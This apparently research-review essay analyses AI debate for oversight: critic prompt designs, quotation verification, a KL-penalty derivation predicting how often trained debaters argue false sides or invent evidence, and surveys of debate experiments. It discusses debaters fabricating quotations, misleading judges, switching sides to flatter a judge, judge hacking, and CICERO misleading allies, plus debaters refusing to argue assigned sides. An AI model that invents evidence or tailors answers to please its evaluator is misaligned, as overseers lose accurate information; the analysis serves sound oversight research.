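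In their 2026 experiments at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues used two critic prompts that come close to the last two standards. The task was mathematics, with a solver called Alice and a critic called Bob. Under both prompts, a critic that thinks the solution is wrong must explain the single error that changes the answer and leave out minor faults. The prompts differ on what the critic should do when it does not think the solution is wrong.

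Under the "Honest Broker" prompt, the critic's "primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost." If the solution is correct, the critic must state that it has reviewed the solution and found no material flaws. The critic fails in its role if it misleads the judge or causes the solver to be unfairly penalised.

Under the "Incentive-Aligned" prompt, the critic must give the strongest possible evidence against the solution. If it can't find an error, it is instructed "Do not suggest that the solution is correct", on the grounds that mistakes are difficult to isolate and it may have missed one. It must instead tell the judge which part of the solution deserves the most attention.

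The Honest Broker prompt requires the critic to confirm a correct solution, but the critic can only estimate whether a solution is correct. The other prompt's instruction depends on whether the critic has found an error, which it can tell. "I found no material flaws" can be true of a wrong solution, but a judge will probably take it as an endorsement. The other prompt is therefore safer on problems where errors are hard to find. On easy problems, it prevents a critic that is sure the solution is correct from saying so, even though that is the most useful information the critic has.

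Withholding an opinion isn't lying if the judge knows the rule. But Kenton and colleagues' judge prompt for this format describes the critic as "instructed to find flaws, even if the solution is correct". That is untrue of the Honest Broker and only roughly true of the other critic, which may point to a weak spot but isn't instructed to make up a flaw. A judge who believes the description will discount an Honest Broker's objection as routine advocacy, which partly wastes the critic's honesty.

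In the version with a rebuttal, the solver has no comparable option. It is instructed to try its hardest to argue against the critique, with no guidance on what to do if the critique is right. The judge's instructions at least describe this accurately.

One of their published debates shows how a pointer differs from an accusation. The problem asks when three logarithmic expressions form a geometric sequence, and the solver correctly answers 64 and 1/4. The critic opens with "Alice is wrong" and objects to how the solver handled a special case, which doesn't affect the answer. The judge works through the algebra and rejects the objection. The critic could have made a better, truthful point by noting that the answer 1/4 produces the sequence −2, 0, 0, which some textbooks wouldn't count as geometric, and asking the judge to check the definition.

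That critic was well into its training, and Kenton and colleagues found that rewards for winning eventually produced the same adversarial behaviour under both prompts. The prompt's wording matters more for a reference model because its weights stay frozen.

Some designers leave the model no way to concede. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) describes a prompt that tells each critic to point out inaccuracies in another model's answers, without asking whether it agrees. The rationale is that models told only to reason well often flatter each other and converge on one answer. In theory, pressure to disagree should improve their scrutiny. But a critic given a correct answer must either disobey the prompt or complain about something that doesn't matter.

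### What verified quotation can and cannot catch

Prompts work only if the model follows them, but software can enforce part of the ban on invented evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models debated story questions like those in the experiments by Michael and colleagues. Debaters put their quotations in special tags, and a program marked each one as verified if its words matched a passage in the story and as unverified if they didn't. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

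With this tool, an invented line from the first mate reaches the judge already marked as unverified. The opponent doesn't have to use part of a speech, limited to 150 words in these debates, to prove that the line isn't in the story. A debater can still invent things, however. If it writes "the first mate threatened him" without quotation tags, the tool adds no mark, and the judge has to notice that no quotation supports the claim. The tool also gives a miscopied real line the same mark as an invented one.

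A match shows only that the words are in the story. The program will verify the sailors' complaint even if the debater presents it as the mood on the day the ship turned. It will also verify a misleadingly shortened quotation, such as "the men would rise against him" from the sentence "The captain laughed at the idea that the men would rise against him", and words taken from a rumour, a dream or a character's lie. Printing the page number and the neighbouring sentences would expose some of these tricks, though the judge would have more to read. The judge depends on an opponent who knows the story to catch the rest.

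Mathematics problems have no story to search, so Kenton and colleagues dealt with invented evidence by telling the judge to count a solution as incorrect if it relied on an advanced outside result without proving it. They also warned the judge that the solver might cite results that don't exist. These instructions protect the judge without any software, but they also penalise a solver that cites a real theorem without proving it.

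### What stricter standards cost

Strict standards keep a debater from saying what it believes to be false, but they can't help when its beliefs are wrong. Suppose the model has misread the story and thinks there was a mutiny. The protocol assigns the storm to one copy and the mutiny to another. If debaters must admit when they think the other side is right, the copy arguing for the storm concedes, and the judge hears both copies endorse the false answer.

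If the copies share all their beliefs and always concede when they disagree with their assigned side, a judge who accepts the concessions gets the same answer the model would have given if asked directly. So the debate adds nothing on the questions the model gets wrong, which is where assigning sides was supposed to help.

A ban on premises believed false does less damage here. The copy arguing for the storm can still quote the falling barometer, because it believes the quotation is real even though it doubts the conclusion. A copy limited to the most doubtful point might also help by sending the judge to the page with the captain's order. But its sense of what is doubtful comes from the same misreading, so it might send the judge elsewhere.

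When the model is right, letting debaters argue freely may persuade the judge to reject the correct answer. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, where debaters had to defend assigned answers, human judges chose correctly 88% of the time and model judges 76%. Whether debate improves on the model's own answer depends on how these rates compare with the model's accuracy. A judge who is right 88% of the time after a debate would do better to accept the answer of a model that is right 99% of the time, but should hear both sides if the model is right only 71% of the time. A developer can measure both rates on questions with known answers, but has to guess how well they apply to questions whose answers are unknown.

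Debaters could also concede only when they are very confident. If a model is well calibrated and concedes only when at least 95% sure, at most about one in twenty of its concessions will be wrong. Calibration tends to matter most on questions whose answers the developer doesn't know, which is also where it is hardest to verify.

The way a judge uses a concession matters too. Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming problems and visual puzzles, using critics that declare whether they agree with a solution. Debate raised the judge's macro-F1, a score for recognising both correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and didn't help in the other two. It helped when the critic was better at recognising them than a judge who had heard only the solver, and when the judge tried to verify the critic's position instead of accepting it as testimony. A debater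 that concedes should therefore give a reason the judge can check, such as the falling barometer.

Allowing draws might let a debater concede without losing reward. Kenton and colleagues tried this in preliminary runs of their 2026 experiments, but training with draws did no better than training without a critic.

For a reference model that has to defend an assigned answer, the ban on premises the model believes are false seems the best of the five standards. The model can still make a full case for a side it rejects, which the judge needs when the model is wrong to reject it. The judge can also take the model's statements of fact as sincere, but the opponent has to catch misleading omissions. A critic with no answer to defend can follow the stricter rule of pointing to the most doubtful step, and should call something an error only if it believes it is one. The case for requiring open concession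 is strongest in a consultancy, which has no opponent to correct omissions.

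## How the KL penalty passes on the reference's reluctance and its habits

A reference model affects the trained debater only through the KL penalty. The reference's behavior sets the starting odds, and the reward then shifts them by an amount that a short derivation gives exactly.

### The objective and its solution

Let x be the question (with the story), s the assigned side and y a speech. The reward r is the judge's final confidence in side s, from 0 to 1. For each question and side, training looks for the policy that maximises

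expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The KL term is the average of log[policy(y | x, s) / reference(y | x, s)] over the policy's speeches, and β is the penalty's coefficient. Both models receive the same prompt, including the instruction to defend s.

To find the best policy, start with a guess:

guess(y | x, s) = reference(y | x, s) × exp(r/β) / Z

Here Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that question and side add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(guess/reference) + β log Z. If this expression replaces the reward in the objective, the reference cancels out and leaves

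β log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ guess)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is at most zero, and equals zero only when the policy equals the guess, so the guess is the optimal policy. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) call this solution Boltzmann reweighting in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*.

Comparing two behaviours removes Z:

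log-odds under the policy = log-odds under the reference + (difference in reward)/β

A behaviour that the reference never shows stays at zero, however well it pays. Anything else can grow.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. In Anthropic's fall 2023 debate progress update, the reward was the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers on a log-odds scale. A speech that raises the judge's confidence from 10% to 60% gains 0.5 in confidence but 2.6 in log-odds. At β = 0.1, a reward measured in confidence multiplies the odds of that speech by e⁵, about 148, while a reward measured in log-odds multiplies them by e²⁶. All the examples below use confidence.

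### A reference that rarely argues the false side

Suppose the debater assigned B either argues for the mutiny or concedes that the storm turned the ship. Conceding earns a reward of 0, while arguing earns 0.5 because the judge is easy to fool. If the reference argues in 1% of these debates, its odds of arguing are 1 to 99. At β = 0.1, the reward multiplies those odds by 148, so the policy's odds are 148 to 99 and it argues about 60% of the time.

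| Reference argues the false side | Policy, β = 0.1, gap 0.5 | Policy, β = 0.2, gap 0.5 | Policy, β = 0.1, gap 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 60% | 11% | 7% |
| 50% of the time | 99% | 92% | 88% |

With the willing reference, the policy argues in most debates at any of these settings. With the reluctant one, it argues more often than it concedes only if the reward gap exceeds about 4.6 times β, and a developer may not know in advance whether it will.

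These figures assume that every argument for the mutiny earns the same reward. But some persuade better than others, and the exponential gives the best ones disproportionate weight. If half of the reference's arguments gain 0.2 and half gain 0.8, the average is still 0.5, but the policy argues 94% of the time and almost always uses the stronger kind. So the table probably understates how often a fully trained policy would argue.

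The figures also assume that training reaches the optimum. A method that learns from samples may get few in which a reluctant model argues at all. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* (2026) studies a substitute for training that needs less compute, in which experimenters draw N speeches from a model and keep the one the judge likes best. If the reference argues for the false side 1% of the time, a batch of ten speeches has less than a one in ten chance of containing such an argument. Wells and colleagues point out that real reinforcement learning can get further, because gradual changes to the weights can make a very rare behaviour common.

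Wells and colleagues also suspect that the effects of a debater's starting weights and prompts may fade with longer training. That is plausible without a KL penalty. Kenton and colleagues, whose 2026 paper reports no KL penalty, saw their critic concede often early in training and rarely by the end. With a penalty, the optimal policy still depends on the reference's odds, however long training runs.

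### Whether the silence is honest

The concession rate reflects the judge as much as the model's honesty. If the judge is hard to fool and the gap is 0.2, a policy trained from the reluctant reference concedes in 93% of debates on the false side. With the same reference and the same β, the policy concedes only 40% of the time before a weaker judge. The 93% rate could be mistaken for a success of the model alone, since its concessions match its beliefs and the judge gets the right answer.

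Like a rule requiring open concession, this reluctance does more harm on questions where the model's belief is wrong. Figures from separate experiments allow a rough estimate of that harm. The judge used by Arnesen and colleagues picked the correct answer in about 77% of debates, so arguing the true side would get an average reward of roughly 0.77 and arguing the false side 0.23. The model Kenton and colleagues tested in 2024 answered 88% of questions about a source text correctly. Suppose a reference with that accuracy argues only 1% of the time for any answer it rejects, and β is 0.1.

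The policy probably can't tell which rejected answers are true, because a rejected answer is true only when the policy's own belief is mistaken. It would then learn from the average gain across true and false rejected answers, about 0.29, and argue for rejected answers about 16% of the time whether they were true or false. If it could tell them apart, it would argue for them 96% of the time when they were true and 9% of the time when they were false, and the penalty would do little harm.

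On questions the model gets wrong, the judge would hear a case for the true answer in about one debate in six. With a reference that argues half the time, the judge would hear one in 95% of debates.

### A reference that sometimes invents evidence

The same arithmetic applies to bad habits. Suppose that inventing a threat from the first mate raises the reward by another 0.2, because the judge sometimes believes it. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of invention by e², or about 7.4. A reference that invents evidence in 2% of its speeches yields a policy that does so in about 13%, and a rate of 20% in the reference becomes about 65% in the policy.

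To keep the policy's rate of invention below 2%, a developer would need a reference that invents something in fewer than about one speech in 360. To confirm this with 95% confidence, the developer would have to check roughly 1,100 speeches and find no inventions.

Total divergence is a poor warning sign. Raising the rate of invention from 2% to 13% adds only 0.14 nats, while getting the reluctant reference to argue 60% of the time instead of 1% adds 2.1. A developer who watches the average KL could see it rise much more when the policy learns to argue its assigned side than when it learns to make things up.

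The next table combines the two examples at β = 0.1. The reward is 0 for conceding, 0.5 for arguing without invention, and 0.7 for arguing with invention. The invention rates in the first column are shares of the speeches in which the reference argues.

| Reference | Policy concedes | Policy argues without inventing | Policy invents evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues 1% of the time, invents in 2% of those speeches | 37% | 55% | 8% |
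| Argues 1% of the time, invents in 20% | 23% | 27% | 50% |
| Argues 50% of the time, invents in 2% | 1% | 86% | 13% |
| Argues 50% of the time, invents in 20% | under 1% | 35% | 65% |

A reference that is reluctant to argue doesn't protect against invented evidence. In the second row, the reference invents evidence in only 0.2% of all its debates because it almost never argues, yet the policy does so in half of its debates. A developer who measured invention across all the reference's outputs would think the reference very safe.

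The developer can also use a stronger penalty when the reference is willing to argue. At β = 0.2, the policy trained with the third row's reference still argues in 93% of debates and invents evidence in about 5%. The same increase leaves the first row's policy conceding 89% of the time. The penalty therefore works best in assigned-side debates when the reference argues readily and almost never invents evidence.

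### Two debaters learning at once

So far the reward gap has been fixed, but in a debate it depends on the opponent, which is also learning. In game theory, a best response is the move that scores highest against the opponent's current strategy. The KL penalty replaces the best response with a smoothed one, in which higher-scoring speeches become more likely and the others keep some probability.

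The penalised optimum picks each speech with exactly the same probability as a player who scores every speech r + β log(reference), adds independent Gumbel noise of scale β to each score, and picks the speech with the highest total. The policy therefore acts as if it saw the payoffs with noise and favoured speeches the reference tends to give.

There is some theoretical reason to want the noise. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies repeated games where the moves are sentences, so the number of possible moves, N, is extremely large. Earlier work showed that a player who can only compute exact best responses cannot, in general, learn such games efficiently. With noisy payoffs, a player's regret over T rounds (its shortfall against the best single move in hindsight) grows only as the square root of T log N.

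Their experiment is much weaker evidence. GPT-3.5 debated 100 of the easier questions from a reading-comprehension set. The experiment added random noise to the judge's scores that each debater saw and some randomness to how debaters chose their words. With both changes, the judge picked the right answer more often than in the control (one-tailed p = 0.045). Nobody trained the debaters, and neither the theory nor the experiment included a reference model.

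A reluctant reference makes the game between two learners less stable. As the debater assigned the storm gets better at exposing weak arguments, its opponent's gain from arguing for the mutiny might fall from 0.5 to 0.2. At β = 0.1, the opponent then drops from arguing 60% of the time to 7%. The debater assigned the storm wins most debates by default and gets little practice at rebuttal. If its skill slips, the opponent's gain from arguing for the mutiny rises again. With a willing reference, the same fall in gain only reduces how often the opponent argues from 99% to 88%, so the stronger debater still has someone to argue against.

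Researchers disagree about how much a critic needs to adapt. Arcadia Alignment found that choosing the best of ten critic speeches made no clear difference to the accuracy of the solutions. If that holds generally, a strong penalty on the critic would do little harm. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that training a solver against a frozen critic did no better than training it with no critic, and concluded that the solver and critic must learn together.

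The difference may come from how much the solver had changed. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a better critic might matter only once the solver has learned to exploit the fixed one, which may not have happened during its short optimisation. In a long training run, a penalty strong enough to freeze the critic is probably too strong.

Meta's CICERO, an agent that played the negotiation game Diplomacy against people in 2022, chose its moves with much the same formula. Its anchor was a model of how human players move, which kept its play close enough to human conventions for other players to cooperate with it. But human players sometimes betray their allies, and the formula makes betrayal more likely wherever it benefits the agent.

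The penalty also covered only CICERO's moves. A language model wrote CICERO's messages to fit its planned moves, so a promise could match the plan when sent and conflict with it a turn later. Meta's researchers described the agent as largely honest. Critics later disputed this, pointing to games in which it had misled its allies.

### Plain questions fall outside the penalty

Debate training can leave a similar gap. The objective averages over the training prompts, and in a debate run every prompt assigns a side. If any policy were changed only in its answers to plain questions, so that it falsely told anyone who asked that a mutiny turned the ship, its debate speeches would stay the same. Its reward and penalty would too, so the objective doesn't favour the truthful version.

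The KL penalty depends on how the reference debates, not on how it answers plain questions. If a developer swapped an honest reference for one that debates in exactly the same way but answers every plain question with a lie, the penalty would stay the same for every policy. So if a developer chose the reference for its honest answers to plain questions, the penalty won't pass on that honesty unless it also shows in how the reference debates.

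The bound in *Evaluation and Restoration* covers only the prompts used to measure the divergence, so it doesn't help here. A policy within 0.02 nats of its reference on debate prompts could be any distance from it on other prompts.

The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference, and the same weights produce both its speeches and its plain answers. Training that barely changes the speeches may therefore have little effect on the answers. But a model that learns to argue better for false answers may also become more willing to give them when nobody has assigned it a side. Both results are mathematically possible, so a developer can only find out which one occurred by testing plain answers. Adding plain questions to the training prompts would apply the penalty to those answers too.

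### Penalties in actual debate training

Some training methods include the penalty without computing it separately. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or a model has marked one response as preferred. In the solution above, the reward equals β log(policy/reference) + β log Z. Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO adjusts the policy until the remaining difference matches the preferences, and a perfect fit gives the same optimum as the penalised objective.

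Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters with a variant of DPO. They set β at 0.5 and multiplied the judge's confidence by 7 before turning it into a preference, so the effective β on the confidence scale was about 0.07, a weaker penalty than in any of the examples above. With a perfect fit, and ignoring a small extra term that favours the preferred speech, a reference that argued 1% of the time would yield a policy that argued 92% of the time if arguing raised the judge's confidence by 0.5, and 14% of the time if the gain was 0.2. Invention in 2% of speeches would grow to 25% if it raised confidence by 0.2.

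A reluctant reference would also have given this method few useful examples. Each round of training added 7,512 pairs of speeches, half of them for the false side. If the model that wrote them had argued only 1% of the time when assigned a false answer, about 75 pairs would have contained one argument and one concession. A model that argued half the time would have produced about 1,900 such pairs.

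Their actual reference probably did not have this problem. It was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which they had first trained on transcripts of people and GPT-4 debating assigned answers, half of them wrong. They had mixed in one general instruction-following example for every two debate samples so that the model could still follow other instructions. The later preference training, where the penalty applied, used only debates.

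In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models for prover-estimator debate, a format from Brown-Cohen and colleagues in which an estimator assigns probabilities to the parts of a prover's claim. The prover started by claiming that a candidate answer, which could be wrong, was correct. An explicit KL penalty kept the prover close to the base model, an ordinary instruction-following Llama that they chose for efficiency.

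In Guan and Hou's main run, the prover's divergence from the reference stayed almost flat and its average reward stayed mostly below zero. An overly strong penalty could produce this pattern, but so could a reward too noisy to learn from. Guan and Hou favour the second explanation, and their transcripts support it. In one, the prover broke a claim into parts that had little to do with the claim, and the estimator rated everything near 50%. The run therefore provides little evidence about what a KL penalty does to a debater that can learn.

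| Debate training | Who picks the answer | KL penalty | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | The protocol | None reported | None reported; training began from fine-tuned Claude 2 |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | The protocol | Yes, within DPO | Llama 3 8B trained on debate transcripts |
| Guan and Hou, 2026 | The protocol, from candidate answers | Yes, on the prover | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct in the main run |
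| Wells and colleagues, 2026 | The proposer | None reported | None reported; training began from Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | The solver | None reported | None reported; training began from a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model |

Before training their debaters in 2023, Anthropic's researchers listed a model "refusing to argue for the incorrect answer" among the main things they hoped to avoid. They treated this reluctance as something to check beforehand, and reported that their preliminary tests went as they wanted.

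The two runs with a penalty include no reported test of whether the reference was honest, in plain answers or in debate, and no comparison between a reference that argues readily and one that tends to concede. The percentages in the worked examples are therefore still predictions from a formula, and no published debate-training run has tested them.

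## Which models argue an assigned side, and how well

A debater trained under a KL penalty keeps much of its reference model's behaviour, so it matters how often the reference argues for answers it rejects, and how well. The reference could be a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text and will argue if its prompt looks like a debate transcript. It could also be a model fine-tuned on transcripts of people debating, or an assistant trained to be honest and helpful, which argues because it is instructed to.

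### Three candidates

The main debate experiments since 2023 report no results for a pretrained model prompted with a transcript, so the case for using one rests on reasoning rather than experiment. Debaters in transcripts nearly always argue for their side, so a model that predicts their next speech should do the same and rarely refuse or concede. But it will also reproduce the debaters' bad habits, and it will probably argue clumsily if the transcript is clumsy. Its answers to plain questions also depend heavily on the surrounding text, which makes it hard to establish what it believes.

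Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on human and GPT-4 debates. Before any training on the judge's preferences, the model won 31% of its debates against other versions of itself. As a consultant, it persuaded the judge 36% of the time, although it was assigned the correct answer half the time. It may have argued badly, or its style may have been unfamiliar to a judge trained on stronger consultants.

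Arnesen and colleagues report no concession rate, but the human transcripts probably contain few concessions. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, a debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for their side, so even a debater with a hopeless side had a reason to keep arguing. A debater scored −2.3 if the judge ended at 80% for the other side, but −6.6 if they gave up and the judge reached 99%.

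Most of the evidence comes from assistant models, which generally argue an assigned side when told to. They are more likely to hedge than to refuse. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about science and technology. They worried that models tuned to be truthful would exploit vague wording and end up defending the same position in different words.

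One debate in the study by Carro and colleagues concerned American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The true claim was that the policy limited an existing market, and the false claim was that it was exploratory research. A debater could hedge by describing the limits on flights as research. To prevent this, Carro and colleagues required the debater to argue from a broader false claim, that supersonic aircraft never existed. The rule keeps the two positions distinct, but it makes the model assert a premise it almost certainly rejects. A developer who bans such premises would need another way to prevent hedging. Carro and colleagues didn't report how often hedging occurs without their rule.

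| Candidate | Refusal and concession | Hedging | Argument quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model with a transcript prompt | No measurements, probably rare | No measurements | No measurements, probably varies with the transcript |
| Model fine-tuned on human debates | No rates reported, and the debaters it copies had reason not to concede | No rates reported | Weak in the one 8-billion-parameter model tested, before preference training |
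| Honest and helpful assistant | Argues on instruction, but no rates reported for assistants free to concede | Expected by researchers, who wrote a rule against it | Good enough to help human judges in some experiments |

An assistant is the best-supported choice so far, mainly because researchers have tested the other options so little. Before using an assistant as a reference, a developer should have it argue false sides with the prompt it will have in training, and count how often it refuses, concedes or blurs the difference between the two answers.

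### Arguing with and against belief

An assistant might argue badly for an answer it rejects. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this by measuring what models believed before having them debate. They collected 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas and some matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered every question five times, and the researchers counted a model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer, leaving 145.

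Every model debated every other on all 145 questions. Each side had three turns of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner. Elo ratings summarize the results, with a 100-point lead meaning a model wins about 64% of the time. When both sides spoke simultaneously, o3 rated +111, Claude Sonnet 4 +13, GPT-4o −35 and Gemini −88.

Each model also received two ratings, one for debates in which it argued for its belief and one for debates in which it argued against it. All four models rated higher when they argued for what they believed, and the same pattern appeared in consultancy, but the size of the gap varied. In debates where the sides took turns, Claude Sonnet 4 nearly matched o3 when each argued for its belief, but Claude's rating dropped much more than o3's when each argued against it. A model's overall rating is therefore a poor guide to how well it will argue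 a side it rejects, and a developer would have to test that separately.

A second comparison seems to give the opposite result. GPT-5-chat read pairs of arguments on the same question. In each pair, a model had written one argument for its own belief and one against it, and GPT-5-chat was not told which was which. It tended to prefer the argument against the model's belief for clarity, relevance and use of evidence.

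One explanation is that Haiku judged the debates partly by which answer it already favored. It judged each question 24 times in the simultaneous debates, with different debaters and speech orders, and on average picked the same answer 84.5% of the time. Carro and colleagues suspect that Haiku's prior views played a substantial part in this consistency. If the debaters shared those views, a model arguing for its own belief was usually also arguing for Haiku's, and could win with a weaker argument. GPT-5 had to pick the clearer argument, so its opinion of the answer may have mattered less.

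Some answers are also easier to defend. On the question of whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than he has, a debater assigned "yes" is at a disadvantage whatever it believes. Having each model argue both sides makes the comparison between models fair. But if all four models believe the trainer should be honest, this design can't separate the effect of arguing for an answer the model doesn't believe from the effect of arguing for one that is hard to defend. A cleaner test would use questions on which two models disagree and have both argue for the same answer.

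Carro and colleagues offer a different explanation. Lying takes people more effort than telling the truth and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, and a reader may mistake the length and detail for quality. The researchers are unsure whether this applies to AI systems.

The prompts could also have contributed. They told debaters that the judge had a particular character, chosen to conflict with a model's belief, in one case a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The real judge, Haiku, had instructions to be objective. A debater arguing against its belief may have written a speech for a sympathetic vigilante, which could be clear but still fail to convince Haiku.

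These results don't establish that disbelief makes a model's arguments worse. Both evaluators were models, and the questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether the more persuasive arguments led to better verdicts. The researchers call their measure of belief relatively weak. Dropping the unstable questions also removed those a model was unsure about, where hearing both sides might be most useful. The ratings describe how well assistants argue when their prompts forbid them to concede.

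### What makes an argument usable

The developer wants a speech in favour of the mutiny to bring out information. Persuasion is the wrong goal, because a judge who is persuaded has made a mistake. An argument is usable if it leads the opponent to produce evidence that changes the confidence of a judge who favours the correct answer.

Suppose the judge thinks the storm is 60% likely. The debater with B quotes the grumbling sailors, the debater with A answers with the page that dates their complaint, and the judge raises the estimate to 85%. The argument for the mutiny was usable even though it lost. If the debater with A has no good answer, the judge's confidence in the storm may fall, which is also informative because it shows a gap in the case for the storm. But if the debater with B only repeats that sailors often mutiny, the other debater has nothing specific to answer, and the judge stays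 at 60%.

To measure this directly, an experimenter would record the judge's confidence before and after the reply. They would also need to run the debate without the argument to check whether the opponent would have produced the same evidence anyway.

Michael and colleagues ran a debate study in 2023 with 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were members of New York University's debate team. The judge gave a probability for each answer at every turn, then chose whether to hear another round. Each extra round lowered the judge's score by 0.05 points, about what they would gain by raising their probability for the correct answer from 80% to 83%. Judges therefore had a reason to continue only if they expected to learn something.

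Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the debater arguing for the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, which left no time for a reply. Many of the false arguments in these debates might have been usable against a better opponent or a more patient judge.

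When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 might not yet argue or deceive as well as people, or that they might not have prompted it well enough.

In Anthropic's 2023 training run, led by Ansh Radhakrishnan, the debaters never saw each other's speeches, so the experiment couldn't measure how well they replied to each other. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but the judge was also being trained, and the researchers found no strong link between its accuracy and the debaters' skill.

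Khan and colleagues had more success in 2024 without training the debaters' weights. They had a model write up to 16 versions of a speech and used the one that another model expected the judge to find most persuasive. Human judges were 88% accurate in debates, 78% in consultancies, and 60% when they saw only the question and answers. In a tournament between 20 debaters, models had higher Elo ratings when defending the correct answer, and this advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive. In consultancy, selecting more persuasive speeches helped the wrong side more than the right one. An opponent therefore seems to matter, but these figures don't show whether the judge benefits from the opponent's replies or just from hearing two cases.

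Arnesen and colleagues separated these effects by giving the judge progressively more of the debate:

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, with the correct answer half the time | 68% |
| Two consultants, one for each answer, scored separately | 72% |
| The same two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Two debaters who can answer each other | 77% |

Most of the gain came from giving the judge a case for each answer. Letting the debaters reply was associated with only two more points, some of which could reflect the difference between debate and consultancy training. The judge was as accurate after single-turn debates, where nobody could reply, as after two-turn debates. Either the debaters didn't refute each other effectively or the judge didn't benefit when they did. On this evidence, their arguments were seldom usable in the sense defined here, though they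 still helped the judge by giving it something to compare.

Elasky and colleagues found the same in 2026 with much stronger models. In the three pairings where debate helped, removing all the rebuttals left 94–99% of the judge's verdicts unchanged. The critic's first speech produced the improvement by pointing to something the judge could check, such as an input on which a program fails.

The judge's initial confidence also seems to matter. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested people in conversation with a single model, which sometimes argued for a false claim. True and false claims were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their answers, while false claims did relatively worse with people who were already confident in the truth. Unsure judges therefore need an opponent's reply the most. But high confidence isn't a reliable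 defence, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

| Work | What it measures | What it shows about replies |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Judge accuracy, with a probability at every turn | The recorded probabilities could show their effect |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Persuasion and judge accuracy | Nothing, since debaters couldn't reply |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Persuasion and judge accuracy | The main results don't separate them from hearing two cases |
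| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | Persuasion and judge accuracy | They add about two points at most |
| Carro and colleagues, 2025 | Persuasion and graded quality | Nothing |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | How well the judge recognises correct and incorrect solutions | They make no measurable difference |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Accuracy and confidence before and after a whole debate | Their effect is mixed with that of the opening speeches |
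| *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* | Persuasion at different levels of starting confidence | Nothing, since there is no opponent |

None of them reports the full measure. The experiments by Michael and colleagues would be the easiest to extend because their data already include the judges' probabilities for each turn. Someone could compare the probability before a false argument with the probability after its rebuttal, but would need new debates to find out what the opponent would have said without that argument.

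### Whether sides need assigning

Even if debaters argue well enough for answers they reject, a designer still has to decide whether to make them do it. The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues suggest that an opponent is most valuable when the first debater has chosen the wrong answer. When a model picked the correct answer, judges did slightly better in open consultancy, where that model argues alone, than in open debate. When it picked the wrong answer, judges did much worse in consultancy than in debate. The designer can't tell in advance whether the model will choose correctly, so someone has to argue for the other answer every time.

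Letting the first debater choose its side also has a drawback, because it may choose the side it expects the judge to favor over the one it believes. In 2025, before some debates, Carro and colleagues asked models which side they preferred to defend. The models rarely chose against their beliefs when given no description of the judge, but they often switched to the judge's presumed side when told that the judge had a character opposed to those beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini switched more in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more in debate.

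This weakens the case for open consultancy, which relies on a model choosing the true side because that side is easier to argue. A model may instead choose the side it thinks the judge already believes. This is especially likely on moral questions, where there may be no decisive evidence for either side. The incentive to flatter the judge might be weaker on questions of fact. Assigning sides at random removes the problem, but a designer who lets models choose sides should at least hide the judge's views from them.

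Elasky and colleagues provide the best evidence that assigned sides aren't always necessary. Their critic could agree with the proposer, yet in the three successful pairings it cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. On programming problems, a second consultant didn't help as much as a critic, so the benefit came more from an independent check than from extra advocacy.

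But most of the critics' own errors were endorsements of wrong solutions, which an assigned opponent might have challenged. A designer could combine the two methods by letting the critic choose a side first, then assigning a copy to argue against the solution only if the critic endorses it. Nobody has reported testing this combination. Since critics are usually right when they endorse a solution, most of the assigned arguments would be for the wrong verdict. The combination would help only if the judge could resist those arguments and still notice the few that were right.

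In 2026, Carro and colleagues tested fully assigned sides with 507 people and several model judges. The debates covered 100 pairs of claims about ten little-known developments, such as mirror life, and the debaters had no hidden text to quote. The experimenters chose participants so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic. Judges picked an answer and rated their confidence, then read a debate and answered again.

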